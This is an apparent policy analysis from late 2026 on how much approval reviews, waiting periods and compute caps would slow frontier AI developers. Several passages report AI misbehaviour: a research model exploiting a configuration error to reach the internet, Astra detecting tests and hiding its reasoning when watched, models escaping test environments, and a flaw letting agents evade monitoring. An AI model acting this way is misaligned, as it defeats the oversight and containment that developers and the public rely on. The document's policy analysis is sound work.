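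The estimates also assume that companies do what they promise. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for when its pretraining run was originally due to start and when it will actually start. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

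### Waiting periods and compute caps

The AI Futures Project has also written about waiting periods, which it calls "deployment lags", and compared them with caps on the computing power that a company may use for AI research. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but disagrees with Amodei about caps, which he finds more promising than Amodei's plan to block models that pass a capability threshold without enough progress on safety. He thinks deciding whether to block a model unavoidably involves contested judgements, given the state of the science of risk assessment. A regulator can enforce a cap by counting chips, without judging any model.

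A cap also affects the developer's work every day. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts three uses of research computing: experiments, automated researchers, and the final training runs. It estimates that if a company had a tenth of the computing power and cut all three in proportion, its takeoff would be about 6 times slower (80% confidence interval: 3.5 to 8 times), so a one-year takeoff would last about six years.

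For a review to slow a developer that much, T / (T + d) would have to equal one sixth, so the delay d would have to be five times the interval T. Each generation would be delayed by 325 days at an interval of 65 days, and by more than five years at 390 days. Neither delay is plausible for a review. A tenfold cut in computing power is also drastic, and a government might choose a much milder one, but a few weeks of review per generation would slow a developer far less than a severe cut would.

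Having less computing power can put a company behind by a fixed time without slowing its rate of progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. That lag is fixed and is based on how abilities grew with computation in the past. Each further step in ability takes several times more computation, so a company with a constant fraction of its rival's chips reaches each level later by a roughly constant amount. The LessWrong estimate describes a period in which AI does the research, so a shortage of chips slows the research loop itself. The same distinction applies to approvals, which cause a fixed lag when progress comes mainly from inputs that grow anyway and a lower rate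 of progress when each model speeds up work on the next.

Slower growth in computing power has a larger effect than a one-time cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth of AI time horizons as proportional to the growth of computation, so halving one halves the other. Under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the 2019 to 2025 trend continued. The paper acknowledges that its experimental support is limited, and it came out before METR's findings about Anthropic. If the paper is right, a shortage of chips would slow a developer far more than a 30-day review could, and T might stay long without any rule.

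*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours rising caps, with a rate of increase that regulators can adjust, over a single complete pause. Nobody knows in advance when a slowdown will be most useful, and a pause that comes too early may gain little or even do harm. It would combine a hard cap on total research computing with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on individual training runs. Once-per-generation approval is less adjustable, because the regulator can act only when a new generation comes up, but it gives the regulator regular occasions to reconsider as evidence comes in.

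A developer may also catch up if the government later drops the rule. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that limits on training computation lead to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been once the limit suddenly ends or companies evade it. A developer can still buy chips and improve its algorithms while it waits for approval, so it would already have much of what it needs to catch up. It would still have to do the research that the withheld model would have done in the meantime.

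## What do a few weeks cost against rivals?

A delay that barely slows a developer's research can still let a competitor overtake it, depending on how far ahead the developer was and whether its competitors have to wait too.

### How far apart the companies are

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Outside estimates of the lead over China are similar, which is useful because Amodei has a reason to describe the race as close, since a narrow lead makes Anthropic's delay look more generous. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. IFP's estimate from chip numbers alone is about 13 months, near the top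 of that range.

Epoch AI also estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. That average includes both American open models, such as Meta's Llama, and Chinese ones. If a company released its next model three months late, customers might compare it with a model they could run themselves.

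It is often unclear who is ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, scored Astra at 61 on its own index, level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as Willison noted that day. Astra also trailed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which it says ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Within eleven weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each claim first place on a well-known index.

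If "a few months" means 90 days, a single 50-day delay uses up more than half of a typical American lead. Repeated delays could use up all of it. Suppose a developer is L days ahead of a rival, loses d days in every generation, and has the same generation interval, T, as the rival, which never waits. The lead is gone after L / d generations, which takes

L × (T + d) / d

days. The table gives the results for a rival American company and for the two ends of Amodei's range for China.

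| Lead at the start | d = 30, T = 65 | d = 50, T = 65 | d = 30, T = 390 | d = 50, T = 390 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 9 months | 7 months | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 180 days | 19 months | 14 months | 6.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 365 days | 3.2 years | 2.3 years | 14 years | 8.8 years |

These figures are pessimistic because they are based on the assumption that the lost days add up in full, which is true only to the extent that each new model does the research for the next.

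### What a month is worth in capability

Epoch AI's index allows a rough conversion from days of delay to model ability. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a newer Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. At 15 points a year, a 14-day delay corresponds to about 0.6 points of progress, a 30-day delay to 1.2, a 50-day delay to 2.1 and a 90-day delay to 3.7.

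The two best models on the index in September 2026 were about 2 points apart, or roughly seven weeks of progress. A 50-day review that applied only to the top model would have erased its lead. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, so a 30-day delay amounts to about a seventh of that gain.

Progress on the index is uneven, however. OpenAI gained those 8 points in 259 days and then about 9 more in the 133 days before it released Astra. The loss from a delay is also concentrated in a short period. If a developer's next model is 4 points better than its current one, a 30-day delay leaves it 4 points lower than it would otherwise be during those 30 days, and no lower afterward. That is a small loss averaged over a year, but it could matter a good deal more if a rival releases a strong model or a large customer chooses a supplier during the delay.

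### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, which gives some evidence of how much a delay harms a company's position against rivals. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to continue, so these cases don't show how long a regulator would have taken. A company can also pause when a delay does it little harm, while a rule would apply to every generation. On the other hand, several of these pauses followed security failures that interrupted work already in progress, which a scheduled review would not do.

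| Delay | Length | Reason | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | February to June | Safety, by Amodei's account | General release | Sales of earlier models |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Hugging Face break-in, Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Smaller runs, other research, customer products |
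| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Security of training and testing | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, external hacking tests | Other training |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | From October, still held on 18 November | The model did not reliably stay within its limits | Public release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
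| Anthropic, next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Stronger security and alignment | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research, product sales |

OpenAI's August pause was several pauses of different lengths. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each remaining job separately, moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. The pause also included a two-week stop to reinforcement learning. On 18 August a large run was still on hold, and OpenAI's head of safety research, Mia Glaese, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", as Forkast reports. The large run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

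Research continued during the pause. Experiments per OpenAI researcher reached their highest recorded level in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold, according to Fortune (2026). By then, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Experiments are only a rough measure of progress, since researchers who can't do a large run may do many small ones instead. But the figures suggest that a developer can keep its staff and many of its chips busy through a pause of this length.

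Soon after the pause, OpenAI had more customers than it could serve. It released Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. By 11 September, demand for Astra had put so much pressure on its chips that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of chips loses less revenue from a late release than one with spare capacity, because it could not have served many more customers, though an earlier release might have let it charge more for the better model.

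The safeguards may set OpenAI back more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches, although this varies a lot between jobs. Over a year, that equals the computing used by 73 days of the monitored activity, and the need continues for as long as the monitoring does. If regulators made approval depend on safeguards like these, a developer would need this extra computing even if the regulators replied the same day. A rival without such monitoring could use those chips for research.

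The September pause was shorter but stopped more work. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The company fixed the flaws, cut its frontier training off from the internet and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days. The company could still release work it had finished before the pause, and it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September, two days after the pause began.

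An outside board might have taken longer to let OpenAI restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A board with the power to refuse would probably have wanted to check the fixes before allowing a restart.

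GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of these cases to a refused approval. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and it acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The reviewers are OpenAI's own, sometimes with its Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the case shows that a review can end in refusal, and the developer then has to fix the model before the wait can end.

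### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to the release of Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. That is the clearest statement by any of these companies that a delay reduced its lead, but it is a guess by the head of the company, who wants credit for the sacrifice. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. Its Fable 5.1 still led Artificial Analysis' index in early September, so the company had either kept some of its lead or regained it.

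Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was not sure the model was safe. Claude reached the public in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. ChatGPT became the best-known AI product, but nobody can tell how much of that success Claude would have had by launching first.

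The pretraining delay is too recent to have had a measurable effect. It had not ended by early December 2026, and Anthropic had given no firm date for the run or the resulting model. The company kept releasing products on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It then paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and limited the full internal use of one model until it had done more tests.

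Anthropic had also already shifted dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and security indefinitely, and it is now moving more than 100 others, Rojas reports. The company used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it also trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. Losing 100 engineers may slow a team long after the training run starts, so Anthropic may have given up more than six weeks of progress. But some of the work might have been necessary anyway, in which case the delay set Anthropic back less than it seems.

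### What the delays cost in revenue

No published data isolate the revenue a developer loses by releasing a model a month late, because the available figures cover whole companies. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate a month of sales is about $5.4 billion, but Anthropic would lose only a fraction of that from the delay, because it would still be selling its current models. The loss would be the revenue from customers who left or never came, plus any extra that people would have paid for the better model.

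OpenAI's revenue seems to have grown through both of its pauses. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, after mid-August reports of over $40 billion. These numbers are uncertain. OpenAI also launched Astra between the two dates, so its revenue could have risen even if the pauses cost it billions of dollars.

Share prices don't settle the question either. Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, and the shares fell below that price the following week. On 30 November, when Amodei published his essay, they were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading, according to Reuters in The Straits Times. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not regard six weeks as a cost, but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

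Investors also knew about the delay from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies list many such risks in a prospectus, mostly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic gave no estimate of the loss. The listing price probably reflected investors' view of the delay before Amodei's essay appeared.

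### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland's forecasting model estimates that it would shift the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

Much of the difference comes from what each of them is measuring. Amodei is thinking of Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. Six weeks is almost half of a 90-day lead, and at Epoch's rate it is worth about 1.7 points, most of the gap between the two best models in September. Lifland is estimating when AI will reach dangerous levels of ability. A six-week release delay matters little to that estimate if researchers keep making progress with the old model, because the company can lose its place in the market while its research falls only a few days behind.

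They may also disagree about the facts. In a footnote to his essay, quoted by Rojas, Amodei writes that the smaller-scale research Anthropic has continued "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay". To reduce a 42-day delay to 2 or 3 days, that research would have to make up more than nine-tenths of it. If the research made up a quarter, the next model would still be about a month late.

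Amodei knows Anthropic's plans but benefits if the sacrifice looks large. Lifland has no such interest, though he thinks his own figure is slightly too low. The true delay to Anthropic's research is probably more than three days and much less than six weeks. Outsiders will have trouble checking this even after the new model comes out, because they will not know how good it would have been, or when it would have come out, without the delay.

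How much losing the lead matters depends on what the lead is for. Amodei argues that Anthropic can set an example that others follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a new employee joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best from first place, but concedes in a footnote that it works to some extent from behind. thezvi responds that if a company can set a good example from second place, staying ahead is a weaker reason to build ever more capable models, which also pushes rivals to go faster. On this view, a six-week delay would lose Anthropic money and customers but only slightly reduce its ability to improve the industry.

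### A rule for one company

When only one developer waits, its rivals gain time equal to the whole delay. Critics of Amodei's essay pointed to Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the month in which Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to the plan. The releases show that Google did not slow down to match Anthropic, but not that it gained from the delay, since it must have trained those models before Amodei announced the delay.

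In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called that a pledge the company would never have to keep, "because one of them never will". The November delay has no such condition, so Anthropic accepted losing ground to rivals, at least for six weeks. thezvi is not sure how much credit to give Anthropic in general, writing that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances.

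Security problems may partly substitute for a shared rule by forcing rivals to pause too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta have also reported their models escaping from test environments. If every company occasionally has to stop for repairs, a developer that stops early to make them may avoid a longer stop later, and it would lose less time to its rivals than the length of its delay.

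Sam Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, though getting them to agree might be hard, Siddiqui reports. After the September stop, he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the stop had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and argued for shared standards over caution by one company alone. An agreement would reduce that disadvantage only if each company could tell that the others were keeping to it, and outsiders can't yet check even the dates of Anthropic's delay.

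### A rule for all American companies

A national law would remove most of the disadvantage American companies face against each other. If every developer lost 30 days per generation, companies that release new generations equally often would stay the same distance apart. But a company that releases one every few months would lose more time per year than one that releases annually.

The leader could also lose more than its followers, depending on which models the law requires to wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait, as Häggström quotes it, applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used the same rule and measured the frontier across the whole industry, a company that was catching up could train a model equal to the leader's and use it for research immediately, while the leader would have had to wait. Lawmakers could avoid this by comparing each model with its own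 developer's previous one.

Some critics think the law would favour the leaders instead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection by exempting smaller companies. But a company about to become a frontier developer would still face the full delay of a review just as it began to compete, and it would have less revenue from existing products than the leaders to support it during the wait.

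Chinese companies would not have to wait, so the delay would shorten the American lead. If waiting periods of 60 to 90 days delayed white-collar automation by the 3.5 to 5 months that Lifland estimates, they would use up roughly 30% to 80% of a lead of six to 12 months. The loss might be smaller because Chinese developers learn from American models and published methods, and would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Export controls might also reduce the loss if they kept the best chips out of China, and Amodei wants the United States to maintain those controls while it seeks an agreement.

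OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki makes a related argument about defence. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he says the strongest case for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to protect infrastructure and stop rogue AI agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), he told reporters in August that OpenAI felt an urgent need to prepare for similar advances elsewhere. He also thinks this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and calls racing forward at all costs absurd. How much an approval rule would weaken defence depends on where the gate is placed. If a developer had to wait before capability research but not safety work, it could use its new model to find flaws in its own systems from the start. A start gate would delay the model itself, and a release gate would keep it from everyone else who needs to defend their systems,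 unless regulators gave them early access.

### A rule for every country

If every country applied the same rule, complying would delay a developer without putting it behind its rivals. Useful AI would still arrive later, which would hurt the public as much as the companies.

Lifland and Amodei differ on how necessary international coordination is. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers coordination probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China's government seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead, while trying to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause and wants to begin with domestic law, though cooperation with China on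 safety is one of the three steps in his September plan.

A few weeks of approval per generation would not be a major loss under either position. Lifland would happily give up more of the lead than that, and Amodei proposes to use 60 to 90 days of it on every significantly better model. They disagree about whether the lead is long enough to make AI safe without China's cooperation. So far the two governments have agreed only on an incident hotline and further talks. A shared approval rule would also require each to be able to detect a large training run that the other had not declared.

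## What could turn weeks of review into months?

A 28-day review delays a developer by at most 28 days if reviewers start at once and approve the first submission, whether one country adopts an approval rule or all of them do. The delay can be longer if reviewers send the submission back or it has to wait behind other companies' submissions. If the law is vague about which models need approval, a developer could face six reviews in a year when it had planned for one.

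### When reviewers send a submission back

Suppose a review takes r, the developer needs f to fix whatever the reviewers object to, and reviewers return a share q of everything they receive, including resubmissions. On average a submission comes back q/(1 − q) times, and each return costs another round of fixes and another review. The expected time from first submission to approval is

r + (q / (1 − q)) × (r + f)

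Suppose a review takes 4 weeks, fixes take 8 weeks, and reviewers return one in four submissions, including resubmissions. Each return then adds 12 weeks, and a model is returned ⅓ of a time on average, so the average delay is 4 + ⅓ × 12 = 8 weeks, twice the length of a single review. If reviewers return half of all submissions, the average delay is 16 weeks.

Hardly any developer would wait the average eight weeks. Three-quarters would be approved after four weeks, nearly a fifth after 16, and about one in 16 after 28 or more. This makes it hard to avoid delay by running the review alongside other work. A developer that submits four weeks before its cluster is ready loses no time if the reviewers approve the first time, but its average delay is still four weeks because some submissions are returned. To avoid delay even if its submission is returned once, it would have to submit 16 weeks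 early, when some of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

The quarter is a guess, since no board has reviewed successor runs. The formula also gives every attempt the same chance. Reviewers who already know the case might be quicker the second time, and if a repeat review took two weeks, the expected total would be a little over seven weeks.

The fixes could also take far longer than eight weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A board with the power to refuse would have had to approve Astra without knowing whether it was safe, or send it back. If the board had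 sent it back, OpenAI might have needed a better way to test models, and nobody can schedule that kind of research.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, a strict board would return such a model every time. As q, the chance of a return, approaches 1, the expected wait grows without limit. Westover thinks it more likely, though, that reviewers under pressure will accept weak arguments and dangerous development will continue with their approval.

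Whether time spent on fixes counts as delay from the approval rule depends on what the developer would have done without the rule. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run to improve security, though no outside reviewer had required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing that the company's setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". If a regulator had ordered the same work for the same weeks, the rule would have added no delay. In the example above, the rule accounts for 8 weeks if the developer would have skipped all the fixes, 6.7 if it would have made half of them anyway, and 5.3 if it would have made them all.

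When a reviewer sends a model back, the developer falls behind its rivals by the full length of the delay, whether or not the extra work makes the model safer. But the rule exists to get real dangers removed, so it seems odd to count time spent removing them as the same kind of delay as waiting. The time is clearly wasted when the model comes out no safer, for example because the reviewer misread a test. If the regulator published its reasons for sending each model back, outsiders could estimate how often this happens.

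### When submissions queue

The load on a review panel is the number of submissions per day times the days each review takes. If five developers each submit to one panel every 390 days and each review takes 28 days, the load is 5 × 28 / 390, or 0.36. The panel is busy a little over a third of the time, but some submissions will still arrive while it is reviewing another.

The simplest queueing model has submissions arriving at random and review times that vary widely around their average. The average time from submission to decision is then

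review time / (1 − load)

which here is 28 / 0.64, or about 44 days. If every review took exactly 28 days it would be 36. The table uses the simple formula for other intervals and review times.

| Each developer submits every | Submissions a year from five developers | 14-day review | 28-day review | 50-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 days | 4.7 | 17 days | 44 days | 139 days |
| 195 days | 9.4 | 22 days | 99 days | No limit |
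| 133 days | 13.7 | 30 days | No limit | No limit |
| 65 days | 28.1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the load is above 1, so submissions arrive faster than the panel can finish them and the backlog keeps growing. With 28-day reviews and 65-day intervals, the panel receives 28 submissions a year and completes 13. The drop in the interval from 390 to 195 days may be more worrying, because it would happen if every developer's pace doubled, as METR estimates Anthropic's has. The number of submissions doubles, but the time to a decision more than doubles, from 44 days to 99.

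Returned submissions lengthen the queue because the panel has to review them again. If the panel sends back a quarter of submissions for eight weeks of fixes, the average time to approval at the 390-day interval rises from 44 days to about 90.

If developers have to wait for approval before they start their next run, the backlog can't grow forever, because a waiting developer submits nothing new. Instead, the panel would limit how often developers can start a run. At 28 days per review, it can review each of the five developers once every 140 days on average, however quickly they could otherwise work.

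More staff would solve most of this. A second panel would cut the 44 days to about 29, and three panels could handle submissions that arrive every 65 days in about 45 days each. Developers could also book review slots. Five submissions spaced 78 days apart would never overlap if every review took 28 days. But companies watch each other's launches, so their submissions may well bunch together.

Reviews could take months if assessors are hard to find. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, for a first round of embedded evaluations. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether the company's models could covertly work against its intentions and whether its safeguards would catch them. If a board wanted the same work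 done at five developers and had only that team, one round would take 20 months, longer than the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. Later rounds should go faster, because this one is a pilot and the team can reuse its methods.

Each of the four organisations also has its own focus. Goodfire, for example, analyses what happens inside a model. If a board needed all four kinds of work, it couldn't move people freely between them, and it couldn't decide until the slowest assessment was finished.

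If a government passed an approval law before it had enough reviewers, models would have to wait in a queue from the start. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to develop the supply of qualified evaluators by setting standards for them and ensuring they have funding and access to models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to pace the US frontier* that a system of independent risk assessors would take longer to prepare than their other proposals and might be hard to run competently.

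### Which models need a review

The number of submissions depends on what counts as a new generation, and common practices make that hard to define. Reinforcement learning on one pretrained model can run for many months without a natural break. Developers also release frequent small updates, as OpenAI did between GPT-5 and Astra and Anthropic did while its next pretraining run was on hold.

The third is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The new model can pick up much of the older one's ability with far less computation. ChinaTalk finds that people use the word loosely, and prefers "drafting" for all the ways a follower saves effort by staying just behind a leader, including training on the same reinforcement-learning environments and reusing efficiency gains the leader has already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as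 far behind American ones without this help. A distilled model can therefore be nearly as capable as frontier models without a training run that any regulator would notice.

A law could require approval based on how much computation a training run uses. Belfield explains that governments use computation as a stand-in for abilities they can't yet measure. Developers know the amount before a run starts, so it suits a rule that requires approval before training. The usual threshold for extra scrutiny has been 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and regulators are supposed to raise it over time so that it covers only a few models.

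If the review threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP, it will cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of 10 to 80), and over 200 by 2030. The central projection implies 20 new models in 2026, but one panel doing 28-day reviews could handle only 13 a year. Keeping up from 2027 to 2030 would take at least five panels. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by the time their reviews began.

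A review threshold that moves with the frontier limits how many models need approval. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run, though its low and high scenarios give 3 and 56. Even 11 models a year would keep a single panel that takes 28 days per review busy 84% of the time, and a decision would take about six months on average, including time in the queue.

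A compute trigger can also miss models that matter. Epoch estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that was at the threshold last year with a third of the computation, and so stay below the threshold. A trigger can also miss further training of an existing model. Epoch counts V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, although only R1 could reason at length. Epoch says that some such variants may be significant in their own right, and that a law that counted each of them would cover more models than it projects.

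A second option is to require approval for each new pretraining run. This gives the fewest reviews, but what it misses depends on how developers are improving their models at the time. It would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. thezvi finds that OpenAI's pretraining has since been improving again, starting with GPT-5.3, with a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the rule would now cover much more of the important progress. It would also cover cheap runs for small models unless the law set a minimum size. A developer that resumed pretraining an old model on new data could argue that it had not started a new run.

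The third option is to measure what the model can do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest a combined score such as Epoch's index, with some private tests so that developers can't train for them. The regulator then controls the number of reviews by choosing how large an increase in the score triggers one. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, a review every 8 points would mean about two a year for a developer that keeps up with the frontier, and a review every 4 points would mean about four. If progress were twice as fast, there would be twice as many reviews.

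Indexes can disagree about whether a step has happened. Astra would have needed a review under Epoch's index, where it set a record, but not under Artificial Analysis' index, where it only matched an older OpenAI model. Scores also come too late for a start gate.

A poorly worded capability trigger also lets a developer avoid review by improving in small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The rule would cover a whole model family once any version, before or after post-training, was substantially more capable, and a developer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would face a penalty. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models.

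It also matters whether regulators look at internal or public models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, finds that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones on average from late February to late September 2026, on the index METR used. If its scale matches Epoch's, that is about four months of progress at the industry's usual rate. If review were triggered only by public release, the stronger model would be doing research for all that time. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, counting internal models also raised the estimate of Anthropic's speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, so a regulator that based its staffing on public releases would plan for too few submissions.

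If every approval takes weeks, developers have a reason to save up improvements and submit them together, which may change what counts as a generation. There would be fewer reviews, but each would cover a larger jump and be harder to judge. annawang sees a similar problem with any wait that blocks further training, because developers would then pull out fewer intermediate versions for safety testing. The post's version of the rule blocks only internal use and lets training continue.

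Some proposals don't depend on model generations. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to publish an audited breakdown of their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and to limit the share that goes into making models more capable. Developers would not submit models for approval, so there would be no queue. But somebody has to decide which computing counts as capability work, and Dean and Larsen admit that this is hard to define precisely. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

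### Deadlines and stopping rules

The usual remedy for a slow reviewer is a deadline, which lets developers plan and gives the government a reason to hire enough reviewers to meet it. Its protection depends on what happens if the reviewer misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, as with the FDA's 30 days for a first human trial, the developer knows the longest it will have to wait. But the models approved this way will tend to be the hard cases, because those take longest to review. Under that rule, Astra's testers would have run out of time and OpenAI would have released the model, which is what happened without a board. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, no model gets through by default. The developer still knows when it will get an answer, but it can lose months because the board didn't finish.

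Reviewers can also avoid missing a deadline by returning a submission just before it is due. Suppose each return adds eight weeks before the next review starts, and a deadline cuts each review from four weeks to three, but hurried reviewers send back 40% of submissions instead of 25%. The expected number of returns per submission doubles from ⅓ to ⅔, so the expected time to approval rises from 8 weeks to 3 + ⅔ × 11, or 10.3 weeks. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the number of rounds or by resuming the clock where it stopped. Neither rule helps if work arrives faster than the panel can review it (a load above 1), because the panel can then meet its deadlines only by reviewing less carefully.

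A stopping rule sets out in advance which findings end the review in approval and which end it in refusal. It protects the developer from reviewers who always want one more test, and reviewers from pressure to overlook a bad result. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the way stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to choose the level in a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person to hold the power to stop, and proof that the stop works, either from actual use or from a test watched by independent observers.

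METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists developers' own commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the right protections are in place. But a company can change its own rules. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Tech Trenches similarly complains that Anthropic's pretraining delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides what that means.

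A stopping rule in law would be harder to change, which is also a drawback. A board that had to approve any model that passed the listed tests would have to approve one with a danger those tests didn't cover. Developers would also train their models to pass those tests. If the law required proof that nobody yet knows how to give, it would effectively ban the next generation of models, even if lawmakers hadn't intended to.

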